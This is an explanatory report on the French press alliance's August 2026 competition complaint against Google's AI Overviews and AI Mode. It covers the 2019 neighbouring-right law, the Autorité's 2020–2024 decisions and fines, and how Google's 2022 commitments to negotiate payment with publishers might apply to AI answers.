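# The French press alliance's 2026 complaint against Google's AI summaries

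## The complaint in brief and the law it rests on

On 11 August 2026 the Alliance de la presse d'information générale (the alliance), which represents nearly 300 French newspapers, filed a complaint against Google with the Autorité de la concurrence (the Autorité), France's independent competition regulator. The complaint concerns two features of Google Search that reached France on 22 July: AI Overviews, which are AI-written answers shown above the ordinary links on a results page, and AI Mode, a conversational form of search in which such answers replace the usual list of links. The alliance argues that Google used press content in these features without prior authorisation or dedicated payment, and so broke commitments it made in 2022, as Duchêne (2026) reported in *Google AI summaries*. It wants the Autorité to enforce those commitments. It also wants a decision like the July 2026 one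 that ordered Meta, the owner of Facebook, to resume payment talks with publishers, according to Landauro in *French press body asks competition watchdog to take action over Google AI*.

A complaint of this kind (in French, a *saisine*) is a request to act. It opens a procedure but does not determine whether Google broke the law.

The alliance is a union of the trade associations for national, regional and departmental daily newspapers and regional weeklies, according to the Autorité's *Décision n° 26-MC-01 du 8 juillet 2026* (the Meta decision). Magazine publishers belong to the SEPM, the trade and specialised press to the FNPS, and independent news sites to the SPIIL. GESTE also represents online publishers, and its *Google AI Overviews AI Mode* (2026) gives its field as online content and services. In October 2026, these four groups and the CPA, a group for digital marketing companies,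 complained separately to the European Commission about the July launch, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*.

### How AI Overviews and AI Mode produce an answer

When a user types a query, Google's software first determines whether an AI answer would add anything to the ordinary results, and often no Overview appears, according to Google's *AI features and your website*. If one will appear, the AI model may generate several related searches and run them at the same time. Google calls this "query fan-out" in its current guide for website owners and gives the example of a user who wants to fix a lawn full of weeds. The extra searches might cover the best herbicides and ways to remove weeds without chemicals. Google's ranking systems then retrieve matching pages from the search index, the same store of web pages that supplies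 the ordinary links. A version of Gemini, Google's language model, combines information from those pages into a written answer with links to supporting pages.

AI Mode applies the same method to more queries and harder ones. Google introduced it as an experiment in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025), explaining that users could ask follow-up questions and that the system would carry over the context of earlier ones. AI Mode and AI Overviews can run on different models, so the same query may produce different answers and links. In *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* (June 2026), Google reported more than 2.5 billion monthly users for AI Overviews and more than one billion for AI Mode.

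How often an Overview appears depends heavily on how the user phrases the query. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 13.7% of all searches, 64.7% of those phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Rates were markedly lower for politically sensitive topics. That fits Google's 2025 statement that Overviews may not appear for current events or breaking news, where accuracy can change by the minute. The searches came from a server in Virginia and used American trends, so French rates may well differ.

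The researchers also found that nearly 30% of the web domains cited in the Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same query. A site can therefore supply material for an Overview without ranking high enough to benefit from the list of links beneath it. The researchers then split the Overviews into 98,020 factual claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. About 4% conflicted with those pages, and another 7% had no counterpart in the text the researchers could collect. The remaining 89% were supported, so most of what a user reads in an Overview is also on the cited pages.

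Grounding means fetching pages when a user asks a question, so that the AI can answer from them. In training, which happens earlier, a developer runs a model over a huge body of text and adjusts its internal values until it predicts text well. The model keeps patterns and many facts, but usually no record of which pages they came from. With grounding, Google can link to the pages it fetches, and it can use an article published in the morning to answer a question that afternoon. In principle it can also count each use, which matters for calculating any payment.

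Google gives website owners separate controls for AI answers and AI training. The first is an exclusion setting in Search Console, Google's tool for managing a site's presence in search. According to Google's *Search generative AI control*, this setting stops a site's pages from grounding AI answers or appearing as links in them, but it "doesn't affect AI training". To opt out of training, a publisher must use the second control, Google-Extended. A publisher can therefore opt out of the answers while its articles are still used to train the model behind them, or the reverse.

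### The press publishers' neighbouring right

Copyright in a newspaper article first belongs to the journalist who wrote it. A neighbouring right belongs to a business that invests in bringing works to the public. French law already gave such rights to record producers and broadcasters, and in 2019 parliament extended them to press publishers and news agencies. This right lets a publisher negotiate over a whole newspaper without first proving that it holds the author's rights in every article.

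The right comes from Article 15 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive. Wolters Kluwer's *Taking freedom of information seriously* explains that the article obliges member states to give press publishers two of the rights that copyright holders have, the rights to control copying and making available to the public. These rights apply to "the online use of their press publications by information society service providers", as quoted in IPPT's *Article 15*. Such providers include search engines. The rights do not cover private or non-commercial use by individuals, hyperlinks, or "the use of individual words or very short extracts".

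Member states had until June 2021 to comply. France passed its law on 24 July 2019, and it took effect on 24 October, as Lebois notes in *La Légitimité du nouveau droit voisin de l'éditeur de presse*. As set out in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi tendant à créer un droit voisin* (2019), the central rule, Article L. 218-2 of the intellectual property code, requires an online service to obtain the publisher's or agency's authorisation before "any reproduction or communication to the public, in whole or in part" of a press publication in digital form. A press publication is a regularly updated collection, under a single title, that consists mainly of journalistic writing. The definition covers photographs and videos in the collection but excludes scientific journals. Protection lasts two years from the 1 January after first publication, so an article from March 2026 is protected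 until the end of 2028.

Under the French exceptions, as under the directive, a publisher cannot forbid hyperlinks or the use of isolated words and very short extracts. Neither text sets a word limit. But the French legislature added a condition that is not in the wording of Article 15. The exception for short extracts must not undermine the publisher's right, and it does so in particular when the extracts replace the publication or "relieve the reader of the need to refer to it" (*dispense le lecteur de s'y référer*). In 2019 lawmakers had in mind the few lines of text under a link in a search result. The same test clearly appeals to publishers who complain that AI answers keep readers from clicking. However, an AI answer usually rewords its sources and merges several of them, and it is disputed whether the right covers such a text.

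Article L. 218-4 sets criteria for payment but no price. Payment is based on revenue from exploiting the publications, "of every kind, direct or indirect", or is a lump sum where that basis is unworkable. The word "indirect" matters for a search engine because Google may sell no advertisement next to a news result and still gain from users who come to it for news. The parties must also consider what publishers and agencies invest in staff, equipment and money, how much their publications contribute to political and general information, and how much the online service uses those publications. Journalists are entitled to an "appropriate and equitable" share of the proceeds.

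The online service holds most of the data needed to work out what it owes. The article therefore requires the service to hand over information on how its users use press publications, and everything else needed for a transparent assessment of the amount. Much of the French litigation has concerned this duty.

The law creates a commission that can set the journalists' share if their talks with publishers fail, but it provides no arbitrator, default tariff or deadline for disputes between publishers and platforms. In January 2025, a member of parliament introduced a bill that would strengthen the publishers' bargaining position. One version, which the Assemblée nationale considered in 2025, would bar platforms from restricting the display of press publications during and after negotiations, and a government decree would list the information platforms must provide. The Senate amended the bill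 on 16 June 2026, and in early July it was awaiting a joint committee of the two chambers.

### Why a competition regulator polices a form of copyright

A right to refuse is of little use to a publisher that would lose too much by exercising it. Google is the main source of outside traffic to French news sites, as France observed in its contribution to the OECD's *Mesures Provisoires dans les Enquêtes de Concurrence* (2022). A newspaper that withholds its articles from Google loses readers and advertising, while Google can fill the page with other material. Google can therefore offer poor terms, or none, and still expect publishers to accept.

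Under competition law, a company holds a dominant position when it can act largely without regard to its competitors, customers and suppliers. Holding such a position is lawful, but Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article L. 420-2 of the French commercial code forbid abusing it. In April 2020 the Autorité found that Google was likely to be dominant in general search in France. Abuse can mean driving out rivals or, as in the press cases, imposing unfair terms on trading partners who have no alternative. In those cases the Autorité has also relied on the theory that a dominant company may commit an abuse by circumventing the 2019 law, for example by withholding the information publishers need to bargain.

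This gives publishers a regulator that can investigate and fine, whereas under the 2019 law alone they would have to sue. The Autorité can order a company to negotiate and punish it for negotiating in bad faith, but the civil courts, and ultimately the EU's Court of Justice, decide what the neighbouring right covers.

### The Autorité's three tools

Interim measures are orders that the Autorité can issue urgently, before it has decided whether a company broke the law. A complainant can request them only alongside a full complaint. Under Article L. 464-1 of the commercial code, the practice must cause serious and immediate harm to the economy as a whole, the sector concerned, consumers or the complainant. According to the OECD paper, France's highest court for civil and commercial cases also requires that the practice be likely to breach competition law and be the direct and certain cause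 of the harm. The order must go no further than the urgency requires.

These conditions are demanding in practice. Between 2017 and May 2022 the Autorité granted interim measures twice and refused them about twenty times. One of the two successful applicants, a telephone directory service called Amadeus, had lost 90% of its calls and revenue after Google suspended some of its advertising accounts. Even then the Autorité did not order everything Amadeus wanted. An electricity supplier failed in 2021, in part because it was still winning large contracts. The Autorité rejected another request that year after tracing the harm to the applicant's own refusal to develop a software feature. That precedent could matter to newspapers, since Google said in its reply to the alliance that publishers can choose whether to appear in its AI features.

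A company under investigation can propose commitments to change its conduct. If they resolve the Autorité's competition concerns, it may accept them, which makes them binding and closes the case without a ruling on whether the company broke the law. The first round with Google ended this way when the Autorité accepted its commitments in *Décision 22-D-13 du 21 juin 2022*, closing the proceedings that the alliance, the magazine publishers and the news agency Agence France-Presse had started in November 2019.

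An interim order or a set of commitments carries no fine when it is made, but a company that fails to comply with either can be fined. According to French Business Law's *Article L464-3 of the French Commercial code*, the limits are those of Article L. 464-2, which allows up to 10% of the group's worldwide annual turnover. The same ceiling applies to a finding of abuse. For Alphabet, Google's parent, it is in the tens of billions of euros. The Autorité has used this power against Google twice in the press dispute. It fined the company €500 million in July 2021 for breaching interim measures, and *Droits voisins* (2024) announced a second fine of €250 million for breaching the 2022 commitments.

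Alleging a breach of commitments gives the alliance a practical advantage. To fine Google for an abuse, the Autorité would have to define a market, establish that Google dominates it and show that its conduct there was abusive. To fine Google for breaking a commitment, the Autorité needs to show only that Google promised something and did not do it. Much therefore depends on the exact wording of the promises, which Google made five months before ChatGPT was released and two years before AI Overviews existed.

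## Google's demand for free licences and the 500 million euro fine (2019–2021)

On 25 September 2019, a month before the French law took effect, Google announced that it would apply the law by no longer showing previews of European press publishers' content in France unless a publisher asked to keep them. A preview was the few lines of text under a link, the small picture beside it or a short video clip. In its answers to publishers' questions, Google added that anyone who kept the previews agreed to their use without payment. That consent amounted to a free licence, according to the Autorité's *Décision n° 20-MC-01 du 9 avril 2020*, the first ruling in the case.

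Publishers gave consent by inserting tags, small pieces of code, into their web pages. Separate tags set the maximum length of text, size of pictures and length of video clips that Google could show. Setting the text tag to 0 ruled out extracts, while -1 removed any limit. Google offered no such tag for headlines and kept showing them without asking, because it believed the law's exception for very short extracts covered them.

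Nearly every large publisher consented. By 24 October, the day the law took effect, 28 of the 30 most-visited French news sites had added the tags. The alliance checked 199 sites in December and found the tags on 123. Most of the sites without them belonged to regional weeklies that were still moving online or mainly offered digital copies of the printed paper. In Google's panel of 200 publishers, those that kept previews received at least 90% of the traffic Google sent to the group.

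Many publishers also allowed Google to show longer extracts than before. Google had previously limited extracts to about 300 characters, according to the culture ministry. A study by the agency Mind Media, which Google did not dispute, found that 86.6% of consenting sites set no limit on text length. Google confirmed to the Autorité's investigators that this setting let it copy a page's full text and display it in Search. It said that it did not use the setting as a substitute for a content licence, and that it chose extracts long enough to prompt a click without replacing the article.

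### Why almost all publishers agreed

Publishers wrote to Google that their consent did not waive payment, but no negotiations followed. A publisher that refused consent risked losing readers to rivals that gave it. Links without text or pictures attract fewer clicks, and Google acknowledged that a lower click rate could affect a page's ranking. A drop of a few places matters a great deal, since the chance that a user would click was 20–30% for the first result, 5–10% for the second or third, and at most 5% for the fourth. The culture ministry compared the publishers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by giving in whatever the others do, even though all would do better by holding out together.

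The few publishers that went without previews reported sharp falls in search traffic. Traffic from Google to *La Voix du Nord*, a regional daily, fell by about a third between 24 and 27 October. The La Dépêche group's visits from search engines on 24 October were less than half its daily average for the month. News Corp withheld consent for its British and American titles because France mattered little to its business. It measured a 43% fall in clicks for *The Sun*, but only a 9% fall in French users.

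These are the publishers' own measurements, some taken over a few days, and they may overstate the lasting loss. Extracts had a much smaller effect in an internal Google experiment, raising its traffic to press sites by about 7%. But a publisher that lost both its pictures and its text while competitors kept theirs could well lose more traffic than that. In Germany, after a copyright reform in 2013, one group of publishers refused to let Google show extracts, and their daily visits fell by 8% as readers moved to competitors. One publisher there gave Google a free licence after two weeks.

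The two sides also disagreed over how far press sites depended on search, partly because they measured different things.

| Source of the estimate | Sites covered | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complainants | 32 press titles | Search engines' share of visits referred from elsewhere | 26–90%, about two thirds on average |
| SPIIL | About 15 independent news sites | Google's share of the audience | 8–80%, 40% on average |
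| Google | 200 sites, some of them foreign or not press | Search engines' share of all visits, leaving out searches that name a title | 31.5% |
| Google | The same 200 sites | The same share, with those searches included | About 37% |
| The alliance | Its own members | Google's share of all visits, weighted by traffic | 45.3% |

The complainants' two-thirds figure excludes readers who go directly to a newspaper's site, so it can't be compared with the other estimates. Google's sample included sites such as one on visas for Algeria, and by the alliance's count only 75 of the 200 sites belonged to French press publishers. For French news sites alone, the estimates are mostly between 40% and 45% of all visits. Social networks supplied 12.6% of visits in Google's study, far too little to replace search.

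Google argued that publishers made most of their money offline, and a Deloitte study for the alliance found that national dailies earned only 21% of their revenue online in 2016. The Autorité replied that print was shrinking fast, and that the French press had lost more than a third of its turnover between 2007 and 2017. It saw online readers as the press's main hope of growth, so publishers could not risk losing any of them.

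### The reasoning of the April 2020 decision

The magazine publishers, the alliance and Agence France-Presse (AFP) each asked for interim measures, so the Autorité only had to decide whether Google's conduct was likely to be an abuse. As evidence of dominance, it cited Google's share of searches in France, which was about 90%, compared with roughly 5% for Microsoft's Bing. It identified three likely abuses.

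One was imposing unfair trading conditions. Google had announced its terms to every publisher at once and ruled out payment, which left nothing to negotiate. A dominant company may take reasonable steps to protect its interests, but the Autorité did not consider it reasonable to set a price of zero for all press content. Google gained from showing that content, and parliament had passed the law to give publishers a share of that gain.

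Google answered that the EU directive gave publishers a right to forbid the use of their content, but no right to be paid for it. The Autorité accepted that the French law allows free licences and that some content might merit no payment, but it objected to a policy under which no publisher could be paid.

Google also argued that news was worth very little to it, since news accounted for no more than 3% of searches and brought in almost no advertising revenue, and extracts had earned it nothing in its internal experiment. The Autorité gave that experiment little weight because Google had not explained which revenue it counted and had not handed over the data or programs when investigators asked. Indirect revenue mattered more. News can prompt someone to open the search engine, stay longer and go on to a search that does carry advertising, while Google collects data that improves its advertising.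 Google also takes a commission on many of the advertisements on publishers' own sites. Microsoft, which runs a competing search engine, confirmed that showing press content helps to attract and keep users. The Autorité did not put a figure on these gains, so its reasoning supports some payment but does not show how large it should be.

The second suspected abuse was discrimination, which under EU law includes treating different partners alike as well as treating similar partners differently. Google had set every publisher's payment at zero without assessing any of them against the French law's payment criteria.

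The third was circumventing the law, which the EU courts have recognised as an abuse even when a company does not formally break the law. In the Autorité's view, Google had used the possibility of free licences to make non-payment the general rule. It may also have breached the text of the law, because it had withheld the required information and treated every headline as exempt. The Autorité thought headlines might need to be assessed case by case, depending on their length or how much information they contain.

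Google justified its position by saying that it never pays for search results because payment would compromise their neutrality. The Autorité pointed out that Google had paid AFP for extracts and pictures under agreements made in 2007 and 2010. Google also compared the case to a 2015 decision by the German competition authority on Google's response to a similar right. But the German authority had warned that its assessment depended on the law in force, and the French case arose under a new law.

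To issue urgent orders, the Autorité also had to find serious and immediate harm. Google argued that nothing had changed, since it had never paid publishers for previews, and that the press had been in trouble long before 2019. The Autorité held that publishers were harmed by losing the chance to bargain just when the new right should have begun to bring in money. That answers Google's point about the press's earlier troubles, but it assumes that bargaining would have produced a meaningful sum. In *Interim measures by the Autorité de la Concurrence*, the competition scholar Ibañez Colomo (2020) called the decision remarkable, particularly because it imposed interim measures for exploitative conduct, such as unfair terms for trading partners.

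### The seven orders and the appeal

Until the Autorité issued a final decision, Google had to:

1. negotiate in good faith with any publisher, news agency or collective rights body that asked, and offer payment for the use of protected content since 24 October 2019 on transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria;
2. give them the information required by the 2019 law;
3. keep showing their content during the talks in the way each publisher had chosen, including for publishers that had previously withheld consent;
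4. conduct the talks within three months of a request;
5. ensure that neither the talks nor their outcome affected how it indexed, ranked or presented their content;
6. keep the talks from affecting its other business with them, so that it could not recover the money elsewhere or push them into using its other services;
7. report to the Autorité within four weeks of the start of talks and every month after that.

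Google objected that such measures would turn a right to forbid copying into a duty to buy, and said it did not want to buy extracts. The Autorité doubted that Google did not want them, since it had shown extracts in Search since 1998 and had just obtained wider permission to do so. The Autorité allowed Google to offer zero payment where the law's criteria justified it, and publishers could still grant a free licence or decline to negotiate. The alliance and AFP had asked for an independent trustee to oversee the talks, but the Autorité relied on Google's own reports and reserved the option of hiring technical experts.

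Google appealed, but the Paris court of appeal upheld the decision on 8 October 2020. The court clarified that the fifth order still allowed Google to improve its services and introduce new ones, provided that these did not directly or indirectly harm the interests of the publishers and agencies involved in the talks. Google did not take the case to France's highest court, so the ruling became final.

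### Showcase and the July 2021 fine

By then the complainants had already gone back to the Autorité, alleging in late August and early September 2020 that Google was not obeying the orders. The Autorité agreed in decision 21-D-17 of 12 July 2021, which it summarised in *Remuneration of related rights for press publishers and agencies* (2021). It found that Google had broken four orders: to negotiate in good faith, to supply information, to keep the talks from affecting display and ranking, and to keep the talks separate from its other business.

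Most of the dispute concerned Showcase, a news product Google had launched in 2020. Publishers could use it to present their stories in panels that were more customisable than ordinary listings (SiliconANGLE, 2021). The complainants wanted to discuss payment for the extracts and pictures Google already displayed, but Google would discuss only a wider partnership built around Showcase, with a single licence and a single sum. The neighbouring right was at most a minor part of that package and had no price of its own.

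Google maintained that Showcase was simply a new way of displaying protected content. But publishers that joined had to select articles for it and let readers see long extracts or even whole articles, which Google had not required of them before. The Autorité concluded that Google was using talks about an existing debt to obtain new content. Google had also been able to link Showcase to Subscribe with Google, a service through which it takes a percentage of the subscriptions it handles. (The terms of its licences came up again in 2026, when Google offered publishers an update.)

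Google also narrowed the talks by counting only advertising revenue from Search pages that displayed press content, leaving out Google News, its personalised feed Discover and all indirect revenue. The Autorité noted in *on compliance with the injunctions issued against Google in Decision 20-MC-01* (2021) that it had already recognised those indirect benefits in its 2020 decision, as had the Paris court.

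Google refused in principle to pay titles that were not officially certified as political and general news, citing the reference to such news in Article L. 218-4. But under that article, such news affects only the amount paid, and payment does not depend on certification. By Google's own estimates, it earned more direct revenue from uncertified titles than from certified ones. Google also told news agencies that they could claim no payment for their material when it appeared in other publishers' articles, although parliament had expressly included agencies in the law.

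The information Google supplied had the same gaps. For most of the talks it covered only Search, and figures for Discover and Google News arrived a few days before the three-month deadline. Publishers could not tell how the sum Google offered related to its revenue and its use of their content. The magazine *L'Express* said it had received no formula or data to support the proposal, and the daily *Libération* did not know what value Google had placed on its rights.

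The link with Showcase also led to the finding on display and ranking. Google was free to launch a product that made some publishers more visible, but it offered Showcase only with an overall payment, so a publisher that insisted on separate talks risked being less visible than competitors that had signed. The Autorité saw this as the same kind of pressure that had led publishers to accept the free licences in 2019.

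Agreements that Google signed after the deadline, including one with the alliance, did not change the outcome. The Autorité judged Google's conduct during the three months and noted that the publishers had signed from a weaker position. It left those contracts in force but said publishers might have grounds to seek to change or end them.

The €500 million fine reflected what the Autorité called a deliberate and systematic strategy. It was about 0.35% of Alphabet's 2019 turnover of €144.6 billion, far below the legal ceiling of 10%. The Autorité added daily penalties to secure compliance. If a complainant formally asked to reopen talks, Google had two months to make an offer for current uses of the complainant's content and to estimate its own total revenue in France from displaying protected content, including the share that came from that complainant's material. Each further day would cost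 Google €300,000 per complainant, or €900,000 if it missed the deadline with all three.

Publishers now had a binding right to negotiations, with a deadline and access to Google's figures, but neither decision set a rate or a formula for dividing the revenue. The 2020 orders allowed for an offer of zero. The payment depended largely on indirect revenue, which the Autorité described in 2024 as the largest part of what Google earned from displaying press content. The Autorité had still not decided whether the 2019 policy was an abuse when it accepted Google's commitments in June 2022.

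## The commitments Google made in 2022

On 3 December 2021 the Autorité's investigators sent Google a preliminary assessment that raised the same three concerns as in 2020. Six days later Google (2021) submitted a first draft of its commitments, in which it admitted neither dominance nor any breach of competition or copyright law. The Autorité invited comments on the draft and held a hearing in April 2022. Google then sent four more versions and, on 9 May, a final one, which the Autorité accepted on 21 June in decision 22-D-13. Google also agreed to drop its appeal against the €500 million fine.

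In its first draft, in December 2021, Google offered to negotiate only with publishers and agencies recognised by the CPPAP, the joint commission that certifies press titles. It gave itself 21 working days to supply data, and it offered no yearly update of payments and no way for publishers that had already signed agreements to leave them. The final version improved on all four points, a substantial gain for publishers.

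### The seven commitments

Any publisher or news agency that holds the neighbouring right can now claim payment, even if its titles are not certified as political and general news. Agencies can also claim payment for their material when it appears in publishers' articles. Google had resisted both points in the 2020 talks. An association or a collective rights body can negotiate for its members.

The claim must concern protected content. The Autorité de la concurrence's *Decision 24-D-03 of 15 March 2024* reproduces the definition for publishers: "texts, photos and videos incorporated in their Press Publications". The law's exceptions still apply, including the one for very short extracts. An agency can claim for material that it publishes itself or that publishers reproduce identically.

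In Commitment 1, Google promises to negotiate in good faith over payment for the display of this content on its products and services, using transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria. When the Autorité applied these criteria in 2024, it expected a publisher to be able to follow how Google reached its figure. It also expected the calculation to include every Google service that earns money from the content, and to reflect how attractive each publisher's content is. Google must end the talks with an offer, which may be zero, and update the payment at least once a year, by 1 February.

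These talks exclude Showcase and any Google product or service that does not yet exist when the publisher makes its request, unless the publisher asks to include it. If the publisher does, Google must negotiate separately over existing uses and set a distinct price for them. This prevents a repeat of the 2020 talks over Showcase.

Commitment 2 requires Google to send a standard data report within 10 working days of a complete request, or 15 if an association or collective body is negotiating. Under Google's *Annexe 1* (2026), the version in force since 31 March, the report gives the number of times Google showed the publisher's content in France each month and how often users clicked on it. The figures are separate for Search, Google News and Discover, and go back to 1 January of the year before the talks start.

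In the report, Google must also disclose the advertising revenue associated with the publisher's content in Search and Discover, and the same figure for all publishers combined. It must add the revenue from up to six further searches that users make in the same visit after seeing press content. It must also state what it earns as an intermediary from advertisements on the publisher's site, and how much of that comes from readers who arrived through Google's search engine.

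Of the figures in the report, the one for further searches comes closest to measuring indirect revenue, but it covers only searches made during the same visit. It leaves out people who return to Google the next day because they find news there. Google must describe the data it collects when it displays press content and how it uses that data, but it doesn't have to put a value on the data.

A publisher can then ask for more information, and Google has 15 working days to answer. According to the Autorité, Google shares the most sensitive figures, such as its French advertising revenue from Search, only with the monitoring trustee and the trustee's experts. This protects Google's business secrets, but it means publishers must rely on the trustee and its experts to interpret those figures.

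Commitment 4 gives Google three months from a publisher's complete request to make an offer. If the two sides still disagree, either can ask arbitrators to set the payment. During the talks and any arbitration, Commitment 3 requires Google to keep displaying the publisher's content as it did on the date of the request, according to the settings the publisher has chosen, so a publisher can't lose its pictures and extracts for asking to be paid.

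Under Commitment 5, neither payment talks with publishers nor their outcome may affect how Google indexes, ranks or displays protected content. Google may still improve its products, within limits that are relevant to AI Overviews. Commitment 6 requires Google to negotiate payment for existing uses separately from any other commercial agreement with a publisher.

Commitment 7 covers publishers that had signed with Google, or received an offer, before the decision. They can negotiate again under the new rules and amend or end any existing contract without penalty. Google keeps paying under that contract in the meantime. The commitment applied to the alliance, which had already signed.

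### One newspaper's route to an arbitrator's decision

A regional daily that seeks payment on its own must fill in Google's online form and supply the items listed in Google's *Annexe 2* (2026): its name and contact details, the addresses of its websites, and whether it has authorised an association or collective body to negotiate for it. It must also sign a confidentiality agreement. The request is complete, and the time limit starts, only after the daily has done all of this.

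The table follows a request that is complete on Monday 7 September 2026. The time limits up to the offer are binding. The arbitration limits come from Google's December 2021 draft and may have changed in later versions.

| Step | Time limit | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Google sends the standard data report | 10 working days from the request | 21 September 2026 |
| Google answers a request for more data, which the newspaper makes on 28 September | 15 working days | 19 October 2026 |
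| Google makes an offer | Three months from the complete request | 7 December 2026 |
| Either side applies for arbitration | Two months after the negotiating period (draft) | 7 February 2027 |
| The arbitrators set the payment | Six months (draft) | About August 2027 |
| Either side appeals to a second tribunal | 30 days from notice of the decision (draft) | About September 2027 |
| The second tribunal decides | Six months (draft) | About March 2028 |

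If Google refuses to provide the extra data, saying it is irrelevant or technically impossible to produce, the trustee gives an opinion. The 15 working days then run from that opinion.

Google's offer to each publisher is a share of a larger sum. According to the Autorité, Google calculated this sum in 2023 by first dividing the advertising revenue from each results page equally among the ordinary results on it. If a page earned €1 and showed ten ordinary results, three of them with press content, €0.30 went into a common base. Google then applied a percentage, which the Autorité keeps confidential, to this base and added amounts for Discover, Google News and indirect revenue. It split the total among publishers, mainly according to their audience. Google has since agreed to change parts of this method.

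If the newspaper rejects the offer, three arbitrators set the payment. Under the draft, each must have at least ten years' experience negotiating copyright and other intellectual property licences. Each side names one, and those two choose the third. They sit in Paris, work in French and apply the payment criteria of the 2019 law. On appeal, a second tribunal can re-examine the facts and the law.

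A newspaper pays its own lawyers under the draft, but it can ask Google to pay the arbitrators' fees in full, including on appeal. Without that help, few small publishers could afford arbitration. If Google offers a publisher nothing, arbitration also lets someone other than Google set the amount.

Arbitration has drawbacks for newspapers. The draft made both the proceedings and the decision confidential, so if one newspaper succeeded, the others could not cite the price it had won. The decision also would not force Google to take a licence. It would only require any offer Google made for the content to be at least as high as the arbitrators' figure. Google could therefore choose to stop using a newspaper's content even after the newspaper won its case, although the draft also obliged Google to act in good faith and without discrimination.

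### The monitoring trustee

The Autorité's president approved the advisory firm Accuracy as the trustee that monitors Google's compliance with the commitments. Its agreement with Google dates from 7 October 2022, more than two months after the commitments took effect. Google pays the trustee, on terms that must not compromise the trustee's independence. To prevent conflicts of interest, the draft also barred the trustee from working for Google during its mandate or for a year afterwards.

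Accuracy meets Google and the publishers and monitors their negotiations. It reports to the Autorité every month and submits a fuller report on compliance every quarter. It can hire experts, and in April 2023 it sent the Autorité two reports prepared with their help, one on what counts as protected content and the other on Google's business model and payment method. By 18 August 2023, 38 entities had asked to negotiate over 86 web domains, and Google had made offers to 23 of them, covering 38 domains.

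The trustee can also settle some disputes quickly by giving opinions on whether a claimant is a publisher or agency, whether a site contains protected content, and whether a request for more data is relevant and technically feasible. Google has promised to follow these opinions, but publishers can disregard them and go to court.

Accuracy can't fine Google or set a payment, and the matters on which it gives opinions don't include whether a new Google service falls under the commitments. It may still have some influence on that question. A newspaper could ask for data on how often AI Overviews use its articles, and if Accuracy found the request relevant and feasible, Google would have to answer within 15 working days. The newspaper would then have figures to support its case before anyone had decided whether Google owed it money for that use.

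If the trustee concludes that Google is breaking a commitment, it must tell the Autorité without delay. Google (2023) accepted, in corrective measures it proposed in December 2023, that it has no grace period to change its conduct first. The Autorité reaches its own conclusions, however. By the autumn of 2023 Accuracy thought Google's payment criteria had become objective enough, but the Autorité disagreed in its 2024 decision.

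### Whether Google must inform publishers or negotiate before a launch

As the Autorité sets them out, the commitments do not expressly require Google to tell publishers about a new service, or to negotiate over it, before launch. Talks begin when a publisher makes a complete request, and every deadline runs from then. A publisher is unlikely to request talks about a feature it doesn't know about.

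Google can also rely, but only to a limited extent, on the exclusion of products and services "that do not exist at the date of the complete request". A newspaper that filed in 2023 was not negotiating over AI Overviews, but it can ask to add them, and they already exist for a newspaper that files today. The clause is also meant to protect publishers from having new products forced into their talks, so it would be strange to treat it as an exemption for Google.

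AI Overviews may not be a new service. They appear inside Search, which the talks have always covered, and the exclusion mentions new products and services but not new uses within an existing one. Google's first draft distinguished existing uses from "new uses" (*nouvelles utilisations*), a term that would have fitted AI Overviews much better. The alliance can therefore argue that Overviews belong in the ordinary talks about Search and in the yearly update of payments. Google has a better case for treating AI Mode as new, because it replaces the list of links.

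Either way, publishers would get talks about payment. The alliance also complains that Google did not ask for authorisation, a requirement of the 2019 law. The commitments regulate how Google negotiates, and they contain no separate promise to wait for a publisher's consent.

I think Google's best argument lies elsewhere, in the words "display of protected content".

With grounding, Google's software reads an article but may show the user only a new sentence and a link, so Google can say that it has displayed none of the publisher's text. The French wording is less helpful to Google because both the draft and the Autorité's 2022 announcement refer to payment for "toute reprise de contenus protégés", and *reprise* can mean reuse of any kind. Only the French version of the Autorité's decisions is authentic.

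For publishers already in talks on 22 July 2026, Google had to keep displaying their content as it did when they made their requests. These publishers can also argue that an AI answer above the links changes that display. Google would presumably reply that the links and extracts below are the same as before, and that Commitment 5 allows it to innovate.

That permission has a limit. The Paris court of appeal's 2020 proviso ruled out any harm to publishers in talks, whereas Google's commitment rules out only harm that arises "because of or in connection with those negotiations". This condition makes a breach much harder to prove. A newspaper in talks might show that AI Overviews had reduced its readership, but Google launched them for everyone, so it would be difficult to link the launch to that newspaper's negotiations. The alliance may have a way round this, because Google also committed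 to complying with the court's 2020 ruling, which has no such condition.

The alliance can cite a 2024 finding by the Autorité to support its argument about the duty to inform. The Autorité found that Google had breached the transparency required by Commitment 1 by not telling publishers that its chatbot Bard used their content. It found this without deciding whether the neighbouring right covered that use, so Google can't avoid the duty simply by disputing the right. But the Autorité did not specify that Google had to inform publishers before launch.

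Google's corrective measures also help the alliance. Google said it would consider services besides Search, Discover and Google News that might display protected content, supply data on them and take them into account in its offers. It also promised to describe to publishers how Bard used press content in training, grounding and display, but reserved its position on whether that content was protected. The Autorité took note of these measures but stressed that they did not modify the commitments.

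The current data list has no separate line for AI Overviews or AI Mode, but this omission doesn't prove much because the list took effect almost four months before their French launch. The list covers the "All" tab of Search, though Google does not specify there whether a link inside an AI answer counts as showing the publisher's content. Google and the trustee review the list once a year, and changes normally take effect on 1 February of the following year. If they agreed in 2026 to add a line on AI answers, publishers would receive that data in February 2027 at the earliest, unless they obtained it through individual requests.

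### When the commitments end

The alliance is right that the commitments bind Google until 2027. The decision set their term at "five years, renewable once", and they became binding on 27 July 2022, when Google received formal notice of the decision. The first term therefore ends in late July 2027, and a renewal would extend the commitments to July 2032.

The Autorité decides on renewal. Google's first draft provided for a single five-year term, so the possibility of a second was another gain from the negotiations. The only condition in the Autorité's announcement is that it must give a "reasoned decision". The announcement contains no test, such as whether Google is still dominant or has kept its promises, and no requirement for Google's consent. The Autorité would probably have to explain why its original concerns persist, and the record of breaches since 2022 would be an obvious place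 to start.

The process does not appear to have begun. *French Google case sets example* (Ferrari, 2026) reported in May 2026 that the commitments would come up for review in 2027. It quoted an Autorité official who spoke well of them, saying that "well-designed commitments" could deal with emerging AI issues. This suggests some sympathy for keeping them, though it is far from a decision to renew them.

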